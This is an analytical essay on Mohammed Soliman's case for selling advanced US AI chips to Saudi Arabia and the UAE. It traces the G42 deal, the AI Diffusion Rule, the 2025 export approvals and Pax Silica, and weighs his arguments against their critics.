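# Mohammed Soliman on the Gulf states' AI ambitions and US chip export deals

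## Soliman's work and his view of the Gulf between the United States and China

Mohammed Soliman is a foreign-policy analyst in Washington who writes about technology and the Middle East. He argues that the United States should sell the Gulf states its most advanced AI chips and help build the data centres to house them, because a region that builds on American technology has less room for China's. The Gulf states are the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC): Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Saudi Arabia and the UAE are well ahead of the other four, and his case rests mostly on them. Since May 2025 the Trump administration has moved a long way towards the policy he favours, so his work now also serves as a defence of US policy.

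### Career and funding

Soliman is from Cairo. He earned an engineering degree at the Egyptian Aviation Academy, worked as an engineer and consultant, and later earned a master's in foreign service at Georgetown University. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, lists him as a senior fellow and the author of *West Asia: A New American Grand Strategy in the Middle East*, which Polity Press published in January 2026. He previously directed the institute's Strategic Technologies and Cyber Security Program, according to *Mohammed Soliman*, an older profile from the Foreign Policy Research Institute.

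Soliman also works as a director for the international advisory firm McLarty Associates. According to AGSI's *Mohammed Soliman*, his clients there are companies and investors, and his subjects are technology, AI, finance and energy. The firm therefore sells advice in the field in which he recommends policy. The profiles do not name his clients. In *From Crude to Compute*, his longest statement of the Gulf argument, Soliman (2025) thanks the General Catalyst Institute for supporting the work. The institute is the policy arm of General Catalyst, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies.

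The Middle East Institute discloses that it takes money from Gulf governments and companies. Its *2021 Contributors* (2024) lists $1.76 million from the UAE embassy, the largest gift, and $200,000 from Saudi Aramco's services company. For the first three months of 2023, its *Q1 2023 Contributors* (2023) lists $833,456 from Think Research and Advisory and the Saudi media group SRMG, $375,000 from the Qatari embassy, $200,000 from Aramco and $100,000 from Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor. InfluenceWatch's *Middle East Institute* reports that the UAE embassy gave $1.775 million in 2023 and that the institute's total revenue in 2022 was about $7.5 million. The smaller gifts in the institute's *2024 Contributors* (2025) include $10,000 each from the embassies of Bahrain and Oman.

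The Middle East Institute has a policy of strict intellectual independence, under which its publications represent only their authors' views. The donor lists do not link any Gulf gift to Soliman's work or show why he holds his views.

### Compute and the comparison with oil

Most of Soliman's argument depends on *compute*, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), supply it, and a large data centre connects many thousands of them. These centres use so much electricity that their builders give their size in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

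Compute is one part of the *AI stack*, everything an AI system needs, including energy, chips, data centres, models, software and skilled people. Soliman says the word "stack" draws on India Stack, India's public platforms for digital identity, payments and data sharing. The layers tend to come as a set. A company that buys chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer, usually programs them with Nvidia's own software, CUDA, and would have to rework much of its code to switch to chips from China's Huawei. A sale of hardware can therefore tie a country to the United States or China for years.

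Washington has legal power over the chip layer because Nvidia needs an export licence from the US Commerce Department before it can ship its advanced AI chips to the Gulf. The department can attach conditions to a licence, refuse it, or take a long time to decide.

Soliman (2026), in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, compares compute with oil. Both are inputs to nearly everything an economy or an army does, and he expects control of compute to bring the kind of power that control of oil once brought. He prefers this comparison to one with electricity, which every modern state also needs, because electricity is available everywhere and so gives no country an advantage, while compute is scarce and comes in tiers. Training a leading model takes the newest chips, the money to buy them in bulk, a large and steady power supply, and engineers who can make thousands of chips work as one machine. In the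 2025 report, he adds that a country missing any one of these can't compete seriously.

Soliman cautions that compute will bring such power only if AI delivers on its promised capabilities to a meaningful extent, which he says "remains likely but is by no means guaranteed". The Gulf is more exposed to this risk than most places, because its governments are spending oil revenue on AI as a hedge against the decline of oil and would be left with a large stock of ageing hardware if the technology disappointed.

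The comparison also overstates the Gulf's position, because Saudi Arabia owns its oil but neither it nor its neighbours make leading AI chips. The chips that a Gulf company buys this year will be out of date within a few years, so a country that wants to base its economy on compute has to keep buying them and keep getting licences. Soliman calls the relationship interdependence, since the Americans need Gulf energy and capital and the Gulf needs American chips and technical talent. Whether the Gulf could buy chips elsewhere determines how evenly the two sides depend on each other.

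### Two suppliers

The Gulf states had to choose between American and Chinese technology before the AI boom, when they built their 5G mobile networks. The UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were among the first countries in the region to install 5G, and their use of Chinese technology raised questions in Washington. Soliman treats these networks as the groundwork for the later AI programmes. That is a bit of a stretch technically, since data centres connect to the world by fibre-optic cable, not phone masts. His point is stronger politically, because the same governments faced the same choice again a few years later, with far more money at stake.

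By then the United States had a policy towards China that Soliman called "tech containment" in his review of Chris Miller's *Chip War*. The Biden administration was working with Japan and the Netherlands to slow China's progress by limiting its access to advanced chips. In another piece in the Middle East Institute's archive of his work, Soliman describes technology as the fourth pillar, after political, military and economic efforts, of China's strategy to displace the American-led order, and uses the Gulf as the test case.

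In his April 2024 *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, which advises Congress, Soliman (2024) discussed how containing China also affects countries that trade with it. He said Gulf governments regard advanced technology as essential to national development and want it so soon that they buy whatever is ready to install, including Huawei's cloud data centres. Their sovereign wealth funds (state investment funds) were also putting billions into Chinese telecoms, battery and AI companies. If Washington refuses them AI chips because of these ties, Gulf officials could conclude that the Americans are sabotaging their future, and "they will not hesitate to purchase exactly what they require" from China instead.

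The last step is a forecast that depends on China being able to supply the technology. The testimony lists high-capacity computing tools among China's exports to the region but does not address whether they could replace Nvidia's best chips.

His recommendations were mild. He asked for academic working groups, jointly financed research, and a technology dialogue with Middle Eastern partners to coordinate licensing and compliance. He also urged Washington to stop viewing these partners "solely through the lens of great power competition". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's own chapter later that year, *China and the Middle East* (2024), focused on China's actions. According to the chapter, Beijing works to undermine American ties with key partners in the region, and in the long term may want outposts there that could support its military. Soliman puts more emphasis on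 the Gulf states' own choices. He says they are turning towards Asia as a whole for the sake of their own autonomy, and would rather avoid the problems that come with China's quarrel with the United States.

Soliman's 2025 report describes the Gulf as a third global "node" of compute, after the United States and China, with commercial and technical ties to American firms.

That report is also much more combative than the testimony. It describes a "battle" between two stacks. The United States has the best chips, the leading AI laboratories and the dominant *hyperscalers*, the companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that run cloud data centres on a very large scale, but it is already struggling to find enough electricity for them. China trails in chips, by two to three years on the estimate Soliman uses for Huawei's Ascend 910C, but it has plenty of power. Over the past decade it added as much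 generating capacity as the entire American grid.

His most striking figure is for solar power. China installed more than 210 GW in the first half of 2025, while the whole American solar fleet will total about 182 GW at the end of 2026. However, solar panels produce their full rated output for only part of the day, and the Reuters report that Soliman cites for the Chinese figure had a headline about growth slowing in the second half of that year. The gap would still be very large at a slower pace.

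Huawei competes on price abroad. Soliman says it is targeting smaller markets in the Middle East and Southeast Asia, where buyers want compute but cannot pay Nvidia's prices. He fears that China will one day flood the world with cheap, good-enough chips, but he is clear that it cannot do so yet. In December 2025 he judged that only the United States could support gigawatt-scale AI sites in the Gulf, and that this gave Washington a window to "lock the Gulf into its AI ecosystem".

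This is in tension with the 2024 warning. If China cannot fill a gigawatt-sized order, a Gulf government that Washington turns down has no other supplier, and the threat to buy Chinese loses much of its force. Someone who wanted strict controls could accept every fact in the report and conclude that the United States should set hard terms, on ties to China for instance, while it has no competitor. Soliman instead favors selling quickly because he thinks the shortage is temporary. He argues that Beijing may close the gap in a few years, and that customers who have built on American chips by then are likely to stay. In the 2026 primer he also maintains the older warning, saying that the Gulf has a longer and more complex route to its ambitions through Beijing. His case for selling quickly therefore depends a good deal on how soon China catches up, and he gives no estimate more precise than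 "a few years".

### West Asia and the San Francisco Declaration

Soliman's argument about the Gulf is part of a larger design he calls West Asia. In his book, he argues that the United States should give up nation-building in the Middle East and work on "order-building", meaning a regional order that links Europe to the Indo-Pacific and gives India a central place. In an earlier article, he credited the late Japanese prime minister Abe Shinzō with the model, a wider idea of Asia, centered on India, that was taking shape across South Asia and the Middle East.

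In his 2024 testimony, Soliman cites I2U2, a group made up of India, Israel, the UAE and the United States, and the India-Middle East-Europe Economic Corridor (IMEC), a plan for rail, shipping and cable links from India through the Gulf and Israel to Europe. He presents them as evidence that governments see value in joining the Arabian Sea to the Indo-Pacific, and as a way to keep the United States involved while the Gulf turns east. He does not discuss IMEC's costs or prospects there. He mentions Israel only as a member of these groupings and offers no separate plan for technology cooperation between Israel and the Gulf. He has written more directly about cyber cooperation between India and Israel, where private companies and investors went first and governments followed with agreements.

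The design is more industrial in the 2025 report. A shared Gulf AI network would bring in neighbouring countries and grow into a "techno-industrial bloc across West Asia". Soliman gives Egypt, Jordan, Syria and Iraq as examples of places to find talent.

Pax Silica now has a similar outline, at least on paper. The US State Department launched the initiative in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026) quotes a statement from the launch that makes a version of Soliman's comparison, between the oil and steel of the twentieth century and the compute and minerals of the twenty-first. Israel signed at the start, and Qatar and the UAE followed as the eighth and ninth members, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026).

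On 15 November 2026 ten of the participants signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. They agreed to protect sensitive technology whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile state a military, intelligence or economic advantage, as well as critical infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. They also proposed five working groups, on subjects including supply chains, AI adoption and security.

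The overlap with West Asia is real, since India, Israel and two Gulf states have signed the same American-led text on technology. Europe is joining gradually. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the EU joined the wider initiative in June 2026, and Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* (2026) names Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission as the next expected signatories of the San Francisco text. The working groups are also close to the dialogue that Soliman proposed in 2024.

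But Pax Silica has a narrower purpose than Soliman's. The signatories include Japan, South Korea and Australia because the supply chain runs through them, and the region Soliman wants to build is incidental to the initiative. Most of the declaration is about keeping technology out of the wrong hands. It also mentions mutually beneficial access to new technology, but a Gulf buyer still needs a licence from the Commerce Department. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* warns that the initiative will suffer if partners see no clear benefits from it, and calls for actual projects.

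The declaration has also been viewed through the lens that Soliman warned about in 2024. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) places it within the Trump administration's effort to blunt China's edge in technology. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, calls the signatories "an exclusive small circle" and predicts that shutting China out will raise costs and lose their companies markets. An official Chinese outlet would say so in any case, but Gulf governments with large Chinese investments have reason to consider the point about markets.

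The most awkward detail for Soliman's map is Saudi Arabia's absence from the ten signatories, since it has one of the two programmes central to his case and lies across the planned route of IMEC. The signatories do include Qatar, which set up its national AI company only in late 2025.

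## The UAE and Saudi AI programmes under American chip controls, 2023 to early 2025

Saudi Arabia and the UAE began their AI programmes several years before the United States put any limit on the chips they could buy. In his 2026 primer, Soliman traces the Saudi programme to Vision 2030, the kingdom's 2016 plan to make its economy less dependent on oil, and the UAE's programme to 2017, when the government created a ministry for AI.

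### The two programmes

The UAE built its AI institutions quickly. The technology group G42 was founded in 2018 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in 2019. G42 has companies in energy, healthcare and mapping data, runs data centres at home and abroad, and built the Arabic-language model Jais. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, so a deal with G42 is close to a deal with the Emirati state. In 2025 the UAE released two more models, Falcon Arabic and the more capable Falcon-H1.

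The biggest sums are in MGX, an investment company that G42 and Mubadala launched in 2024. Soliman calls it a $100 billion firm, but CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* gives $100 billion as the potential size of a fund that MGX started with Microsoft, BlackRock and Global Infrastructure Partners. It is therefore unclear how much of the $100 billion is MGX's own. Much of MGX's money goes to the United States. Soliman (2025), in *Sheikh Tahnoon in Washington*, lists its participation in three large 2024 fundraising rounds, for OpenAI, xAI and Databricks, and a planned $7 billion for Stargate, OpenAI's US data-centre project. He thinks Abu Dhabi uses such assets to negotiate better terms from Washington.

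Saudi Arabia set up its data and AI authority, SDAIA, in 2019. SDAIA's national strategy aims to put the kingdom among the top AI nations by 2030. Soliman (2025), in *Realigning US-Saudi relations for the AI era*, cites $14.9 billion of AI investments announced at LEAP, a technology fair in Riyadh. They include $1.5 billion for Groq, an American chip start-up, to expand a data centre in Dammam for inference (running trained models). He also counts 33 data centres in operation and 42 under development. Those under development would add about 2.2 GW, nearly seven times the existing capacity. Most of that was still only planned when he wrote, and he takes the announcements largely at face value.

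Soliman cites the Oxford Insights index of government readiness for AI, which ranked the UAE 13th and Saudi Arabia 22nd in 2024. In 2025, after Oxford Insights changed its method, Saudi Arabia ranked 15th and the UAE 19th.

### Licences for Nvidia chips

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In 2023 it extended the licence requirement to other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE. US officials worried that chips sold to the Gulf could be shipped on to China or used by Chinese companies in the Gulf.

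Both countries had given Washington some reason to worry. In September 2023, Huawei opened a cloud region, a group of data centres used to sell computing over the internet, in Riyadh. John Calabrese, in *AI and the U.S.-Gulf Tech Axis*, describes how Huawei and Alibaba had won business in 5G, cloud services and "smart city" projects by offering cheap, complete packages quickly and with few political conditions. American officials mostly responded with warnings and pressure, and had no comparable package to offer.

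In October 2023 Soliman wrote *Navigating the US-China AI Race in the Gulf* for Third Way, a Washington think tank where he is a visiting fellow. The article explained that Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips and AMD's MI300, which companies use to train large language models, now needed a licence (Soliman 2023). It is not quite consistent about how strict the rules were. Its summary says they "appear to deny" licences to the two countries, while the body reports the Commerce Department's statement that it had not banned sales to the Middle East. In the autumn of 2023 nobody outside the department could tell how readily it would grant licences.

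His conclusion was calmer than his later writing. He pointed out that the United States protects the Gulf states militarily without expecting them to agree with it on everything, and that the relationship had survived disputes over oil production and the Gulf states' interest in the BRICS group. He expected it to survive this dispute too, provided that American officials explained themselves. He thought Gulf leaders might seek "partial technological decoupling from the US" if they came to believe that Washington meant to deny them chips in the long run.

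### Microsoft and G42

G42 was the hardest case because it had partnerships with Huawei and the Chinese genetics company BGI, a stake in TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and a $10 billion investment fund with an office in Shanghai. In *China, the US, and the battle for Middle Eastern technology*, Soliman (2024) attributes these ties to pragmatism. China sold good technology cheaply and was more willing than the Americans to share intellectual property and form joint ventures.

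The ties became a public problem in November 2023, when the New York Times reported on them. Within weeks G42 announced that it would cut off its Chinese suppliers. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). By February 2024 the group had sold its ByteDance stake, and its investment fund said it had divested all its Chinese holdings.

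In April Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, according to Fortune (2024), and the two companies agreed to support a $1 billion fund to train developers, as AGBI's *Microsoft invests in UAE's AI leader G42* (2024) reported. Nover, in *Biden, Microsoft, and the United Arab Emirates*, cites a New York Times report that the Biden administration "largely orchestrated" the deal. Al-Monitor's *With China rivalry in mind, UAE's Sheikh Tahnoon hits tech reset* (2024) traces it to closed-door talks in which G42 agreed to give up Chinese technology for American. In June a White House adviser, Tarun Chhabra, publicly welcomed the investment because it had pushed out Huawei. Reuters Breakingviews' *Microsoft's G42 deal puts UAE in America's AI tent* (2024) concluded that the UAE could no longer stay neutral, at least in AI.

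The unusual part was an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, was between Microsoft and G42. The companies drew it up in consultation with both governments. They promised to tighten security in their shared infrastructure and to obey American and international rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business conduct. Soliman does not discuss who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach, but he points out that Smith's board seat gave Microsoft a better view of what G42 was doing.

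Some Republicans in Congress wanted more than that. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42. In July Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, who each chaired a House committee, asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42's Chinese ties before the Microsoft deal went any further. In his May 2024 article, Soliman mentions American concerns about data and security but does not address the case for delaying the deal.

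American concerns about Chinese technology had some basis. G42 could sell its shares in Chinese companies in a few weeks, but removing Chinese equipment takes longer, and in May Soliman himself wrote only that the group had "started to gradually phase out" Chinese technologies. G42's promises also covered only one company. Calabrese, writing in 2025, still found Chinese-built systems in the Gulf's 5G networks and smart cities. American doubts about G42 also persisted. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) mentions G42's reported ties to Huawei as a likely reason for the State Department's later caution over sensitive technology.

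Soliman saw the deal as a model for other countries, a "blueprint" that protected American technology while helping partners build their own capabilities. He said Washington could use its terms elsewhere in the Gulf, but thought it premature to speak of an "AI alliance" because the UAE would go on pursuing its own interests. According to the article, he had made the blueprint argument in his April testimony to Congress's China commission. The written testimony does not mention Microsoft or G42, so if he made the argument there, he made it orally.

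It is less clear that other countries could copy G42's approach. G42 had a powerful chairman who could order the break with China, Chinese assets it could afford to sell, and an American partner willing to invest $1.5 billion. Saudi Arabia's first big agreement after the G42 deal looked quite different.

### Google and the Public Investment Fund

In October 2024 Google Cloud and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), announced an AI hub near Dammam, where Google had opened a cloud region the year before. Soliman (2024) describes the terms in *Beyond oil*. PIF would pay for a larger data centre, which Google would run. The partners would jointly sell Google's AI services to customers in the region and abroad, and would train Saudi workers. The hub would have GPUs and Google's own AI chips, tensor processing units.

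In the Emirati deal, an American company invested in a Gulf one, whereas in the Saudi deal a Gulf fund paid for an American company's expansion. Soliman thinks the difference in control matters more. The Microsoft deal involved H100 chips and a private network, and it might lead to jointly developed AI. Google would keep its *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which would let anyone who had them run the model. PIF would get access to commercial services in a building that Google would probably control completely.

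This made the Saudi agreement easier for Washington to accept, but left the kingdom with less technology of its own. Soliman presents the hub as a bold step towards Saudi leadership in AI, which is slightly at odds with his own description of it as an expansion of Google's existing business. He thought Google would probably coordinate with the National Security Council and the Commerce Department, but cited no evidence.

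He also told The National that the kingdom's energy surplus attracts companies like Google (*Google's new AI hub in Saudi Arabia to focus on localised apps*, 2024). PIF's own announcement was more modest, referring to the "prospect" of reliable and affordable renewable power for the hub. In May 2025, Google Cloud (2025) still described the hub's offerings in the future tense.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

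The Biden administration encouraged deals like these while it tightened the controls on chips, as CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* notes. In one attempt to combine the two policies, the Commerce Department let data centres apply to become "validated end users" in the autumn of 2024. Freifeld explained in *US sets new rule that could spur AI chip shipments* that a centre that passed the security review could receive chips under a general authorisation, so its suppliers would not need a new licence for each sale. Dent and Rumley (2024), in *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf*, shared Soliman's worry that overprotective controls would drive Gulf buyers to America's adversaries.

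In the last week of Biden's presidency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and, for the first time, controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. It sorted countries into three groups, which commentators call tiers.

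| Tier | Countries | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Mostly no licence, if the buyer certifies that it meets certain conditions |
| 2 | All others, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Israel and India | Licences up to a national cap, with other routes for small orders and validated data centres |
| 3 | Macau and countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran | Existing near-total restrictions stay in place |

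The cap limited total processing performance, a measure of how much calculation a chip can do. Each Tier 2 country had an allowance of 790 million for 2025 to 2027, which the law firm Perkins Coie puts at roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. A government that gave Washington satisfactory security commitments could get up to twice as much, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*.

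The cap of 50,000 chips was very low for a country with ambitions on the Gulf states' scale. Soliman later estimated that a gigawatt of data centre capacity holds 500,000 advanced chips, so 50,000 would fill a tenth of a gigawatt. Saudi Arabia alone had 2.2 GW of data centres under development, though by no means all of that was for AI. But validated data centres could obtain far more chips, so the cap mattered most to buyers who could not or would not meet the American security conditions.

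The bureau's officials argued that every export of advanced AI, or of the means to make it, adds some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is an ally. They pointed to Chinese companies that had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. They also feared that the most capable models would help people build weapons of mass destruction or launch cyberattacks, and wanted time to understand each generation before its weights spread. Training such models takes very large clusters of chips, so a limit on large clusters would not affect most ordinary trade. Foreign customers could still use American models over the internet. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) read the rule as a compromise between spreading American technology and keeping the most powerful systems physically in the hands of the United States and its closest allies.

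Pasquali (2025) noted in *Tighter US chip rules offer challenges and opportunities* that no Middle Eastern country was in the first tier, although some industry experts thought the news was not all bad for the Gulf. In February, Microsoft, which had an obvious commercial interest, asked the Trump administration to loosen the limits on a group of countries that included the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Halligan (2025) reported in *Microsoft urges rule change on US exports of AI chips to Gulf* that Smith warned the limits would give China a strategic advantage.

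Soliman's earliest known comment on the rule, which appeared in January 2025, dates from 15 April. He wrote that Tier 2 status threatened the UAE's plans and again recommended the G42 deal as a "scalable model". He made his full case on 5 May in the article on Saudi Arabia, arguing that the rule penalised partners to stop leaks to China. He also expected American companies to lose sales under the rule, while Huawei and Alibaba Cloud offered complete AI systems across the developing world with none of Washington's safeguards. He thought the rule wrongly assumed that the United States would keep its monopoly on compute while the chokepoints slowed China's progress.

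The evidence for that last objection was weak. Soliman relied mainly on a new Huawei processor that the company was only preparing to test, and by December he wrote that China still could not supply gigawatt-sized sites abroad. The commercial objection is stronger, because American companies would lose sales above the cap whether or not Huawei could take them.

Soliman proposed replacing the tiers with one worldwide licensing system with binding agreements between governments. Saudi Arabia would accept strict export controls, standards for validated end users and joint oversight of infrastructure, and would get broader access to American chips and models in return. Much of this was already in the rule, which had a worldwide licence requirement, a route for validated users and a larger allowance for governments that made security commitments. Soliman wanted to change the fixed ranking and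 the ceiling so that a country could negotiate better terms. He modelled the agreements on the assurances in the G42 deal, but those bound two companies, and a treaty-like commitment by the Saudi state would have been new.

Washington dropped the rule about a week later, just before Trump's visit to the Gulf. The bureau told its officials not to enforce it and promised a formal notice of withdrawal and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. This happened before exporters had to start complying on 15 May, so it is unknown whether the caps would have slowed the Gulf programmes or pushed them towards China. The 2023 licence requirement stayed in force for both countries.

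## The 2025 Gulf agreements and the approval of chip exports

Donald Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in May 2025, just after his administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. According to a later Foreign Affairs article, he agreed to sell advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE and to back huge data-centre campuses in the Gulf for American companies to use. The Gulf governments promised to invest tens of billions of dollars in AI in the United States.

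### The May agreements and the first licences

Saudi Arabia's share of the deals went largely to Humain, the state-owned AI company it launched the same month. Nvidia and Qualcomm announced partnerships with Humain in May and supply its chips, while Amazon provides its cloud services, according to the Atlantic Council's *American AI leadership can open a new chapter for Middle East integration*. Soliman cites Humain's targets of 1.9 GW of data centres by 2030 and 6.6 GW by 2034. The 2034 target is roughly twenty times the data-centre capacity that the whole kingdom had running in the spring of 2025, so it is best read as an ambition.

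The UAE announced a 10-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually hold 5 GW of data centres. Hancock (2026) writes in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* that it would be the largest such facility outside the United States. The first part, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster that G42 (2025) says it is building for OpenAI, with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank as partners. Soliman mistakenly calls Stargate UAE a plan for a 5 GW campus at one point in his December 2025 report, but describes it correctly later.

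For decades the United States and the Gulf monarchies exchanged oil for security. Soliman thinks technology is now becoming part of that bargain. Soliman (2026) calls the new policy "Compute Diplomacy" in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, and in the December report he wants the two sides to formalize it in an AI compact. Security still seems to be part of the bargain. In July 2026 Washington made it easier to export both AI chips and military equipment to the UAE in the same announcement, and Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, linked the decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran.

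The May visit produced a US-UAE "AI Acceleration Partnership", but the Bureau of Industry and Security did not approve the first exports under it until October 2025. Soliman says the approval came with confirmation that the UAE would make a reciprocal investment in the United States. So Washington seems to have wanted investment as well as security promises, which is relevant to his call for a more predictable process.

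### The November authorisation

On 19 November 2025, while the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, was visiting Washington, the Commerce Department went further and authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Earlier that day, Hancock reports, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips.

In his January 2026 memo, Soliman compares the 35,000 chips with the roughly 500,000 that a gigawatt of compute requires. The sale is therefore enough for 7% of a gigawatt, or about 70 megawatts (MW).

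Soliman treats 35,000 chips as the total for both companies, which is probably wrong. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* is ambiguous: "Both companies are receiving approvals to purchase the equivalent of up to 35,000" chips. But Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, cited a statement the department emailed to Bloomberg and reported that the limit was 35,000 *each*. That would make the total 70,000 chips, or 14% of a gigawatt.

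| | Chips | Power at 500,000 chips per GW |
|---|---|---|
| November approval, if 35,000 is the total | 35,000 | 70 MW |
| November approval, if 35,000 is for each company | 70,000 | 140 MW |
| Stargate UAE | 500,000 | 1 GW |
| Humain's planned purchases | 600,000 | 1.2 GW |
| Whole Abu Dhabi campus | 2.5 million | 5 GW |

The ratio is rough. It assumes 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and everything else in the building. Humain's October 2026 plan with Nvidia, which Hancock describes, has around 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 MW, or about 3.1 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, a gigawatt would power only about 320,000 chips, and 35,000 chips would need nearly 110 MW. The approval is still small compared with the gigawatt-scale plans in the table, but not compared with the Biden rule's cap of about 50,000 GPUs per country.

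Soliman considers the precedent more important than the number of chips. In the Middle East Institute memo, he calls the sale modest but says it sets up the legal and regulatory mechanism for a massive build-up in both countries. He hopes Washington will offer the same "plug-and-play" terms to the other Gulf states, East Africa and South Asia. American cloud companies and AI laboratories would also gain a government-approved base for serving customers in Asia and Africa.

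For the UAE, he has been largely right so far. Freifeld reports that since the July 2026 change, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies operating in the country, including Amazon, Apple and xAI, no longer need licences for AI chips. The 35,000 limit stopped mattering to G42 in less than eight months. But Humain could not rely on the July decision, because it concerned the UAE. And if the UAE earned that decision partly by helping with Iran, the November paperwork was only part of the reason. Other countries that copy the paperwork may not get the same result.

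In the memo, Soliman also asks the Commerce Department to publish the "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that it attached to the approvals. He says these should cover the physical security of sites, cybersecurity and the leakage of technology to restricted countries. When the department announced the approvals, it was still discussing the requirements with the companies, so outsiders could not judge how strict they were.

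The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, wants the same clarification because it worries about enforcement, whereas Soliman mostly presents published rules as a way to give chipmakers and data-centre operators the certainty to invest. The think tank asks Congress to raise the Bureau of Industry and Security's budget for 2026 from $171 million to about $303 million. Soliman does not specify in his memo who would carry out inspections. This seems a serious gap, since a published rule that nobody can check would do more to reassure investors than to stop smugglers.

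Soliman also asks for a standard timeline between approval and delivery. Advanced chips are soon surpassed, so a shipment held up for a year in what he calls "regulatory fog" loses much of its value before anyone uses it.

### What Soliman asks of Washington

In the December 2025 report, Soliman recommends, among other measures, that the United States designate the GCC countries "trusted AI allies", a status that would bring faster and more predictable export decisions. He argues that "stringent approval processes" should not hold up data centres in the Gulf, because both sides benefit from finishing them soon.

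Soliman also wants changes to CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments in the United States for national security risks. CFIUS judges Gulf state funds' investments in American AI companies and chip plants case by case. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have some exemptions, and investors from elsewhere can reduce scrutiny by, for example, taking a passive stake of less than 10%. Soliman proposes an expedited track for trusted AI allies, with advance clearance for whole categories of investment: semiconductor facilities, data centres and AI research partnerships.

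The track would come with conditions on the end users, the staff on site, the physical location of the equipment, and which technology partners are core and which secondary. These conditions are sensible, but Soliman oddly attaches them to the investments, while for the exports he asks mainly for speed. Washington needs to know who is using Nvidia servers in Riyadh, and whether the servers are still there, much more than it needs to know the location of a data centre in Texas that a Saudi fund has helped to pay for. The January memo partly fixes this by asking for published security standards.

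The single label is also in some tension with Soliman's account of how trust works. He acknowledges that CFIUS assesses each country separately, that every Gulf state must meet the technology criteria by itself, and that the six are at very different stages. If each state still has to qualify alone, it's hard to see what a shared designation would add for Kuwait or Oman apart from a political signal.

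### The dispute over offshoring

Some critics think the data centres should not be in the Gulf at all. A few days before Trump's trip, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), both fellows at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* that the United States had freed itself from dependence on the region's oil and should not come to depend on the region for AI. Their article opens with Russia's sale of Alaska for $7.2 million in 1867, decades before geologists struck oil there. They seem to be comparing Washington to the tsar, selling something cheaply because it does not yet understand its value.

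Soliman's favourite comparison, of compute to oil, can also be used against him. If compute will matter in this century as oil did in the last, an American might well conclude that it should stay at home or with close friends. Soliman says the critics would instead concentrate construction in traditional allies such as Canada, Norway, Finland and Australia.

Soliman replied in a July 2025 article in Foreign Policy, which the Middle East Institute summarises. He warned that if Washington turned away willing partners out of suspicion, or because they are not democracies, China would quickly take its place. In the December report he answers more carefully that the United States can build at home and with its closest allies, build in the Gulf at the same time, and link the Gulf's data centres to Europe's. He argues that the alliances with Canada or Norway would survive even if those countries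 did not get all the data centres, whereas American influence in the Gulf could weaken badly if Washington stays away and its competitors do not.

The point about alliances is a good one, since Canada will not switch to Huawei just because OpenAI has built in Abu Dhabi. But the claim that the United States can do everything at once depends on having enough chips. Soliman concedes that without more factories, the allocation of chips "inevitably risks becoming zero-sum", because a chip that goes to the Gulf might not be available to Europe or another ally.

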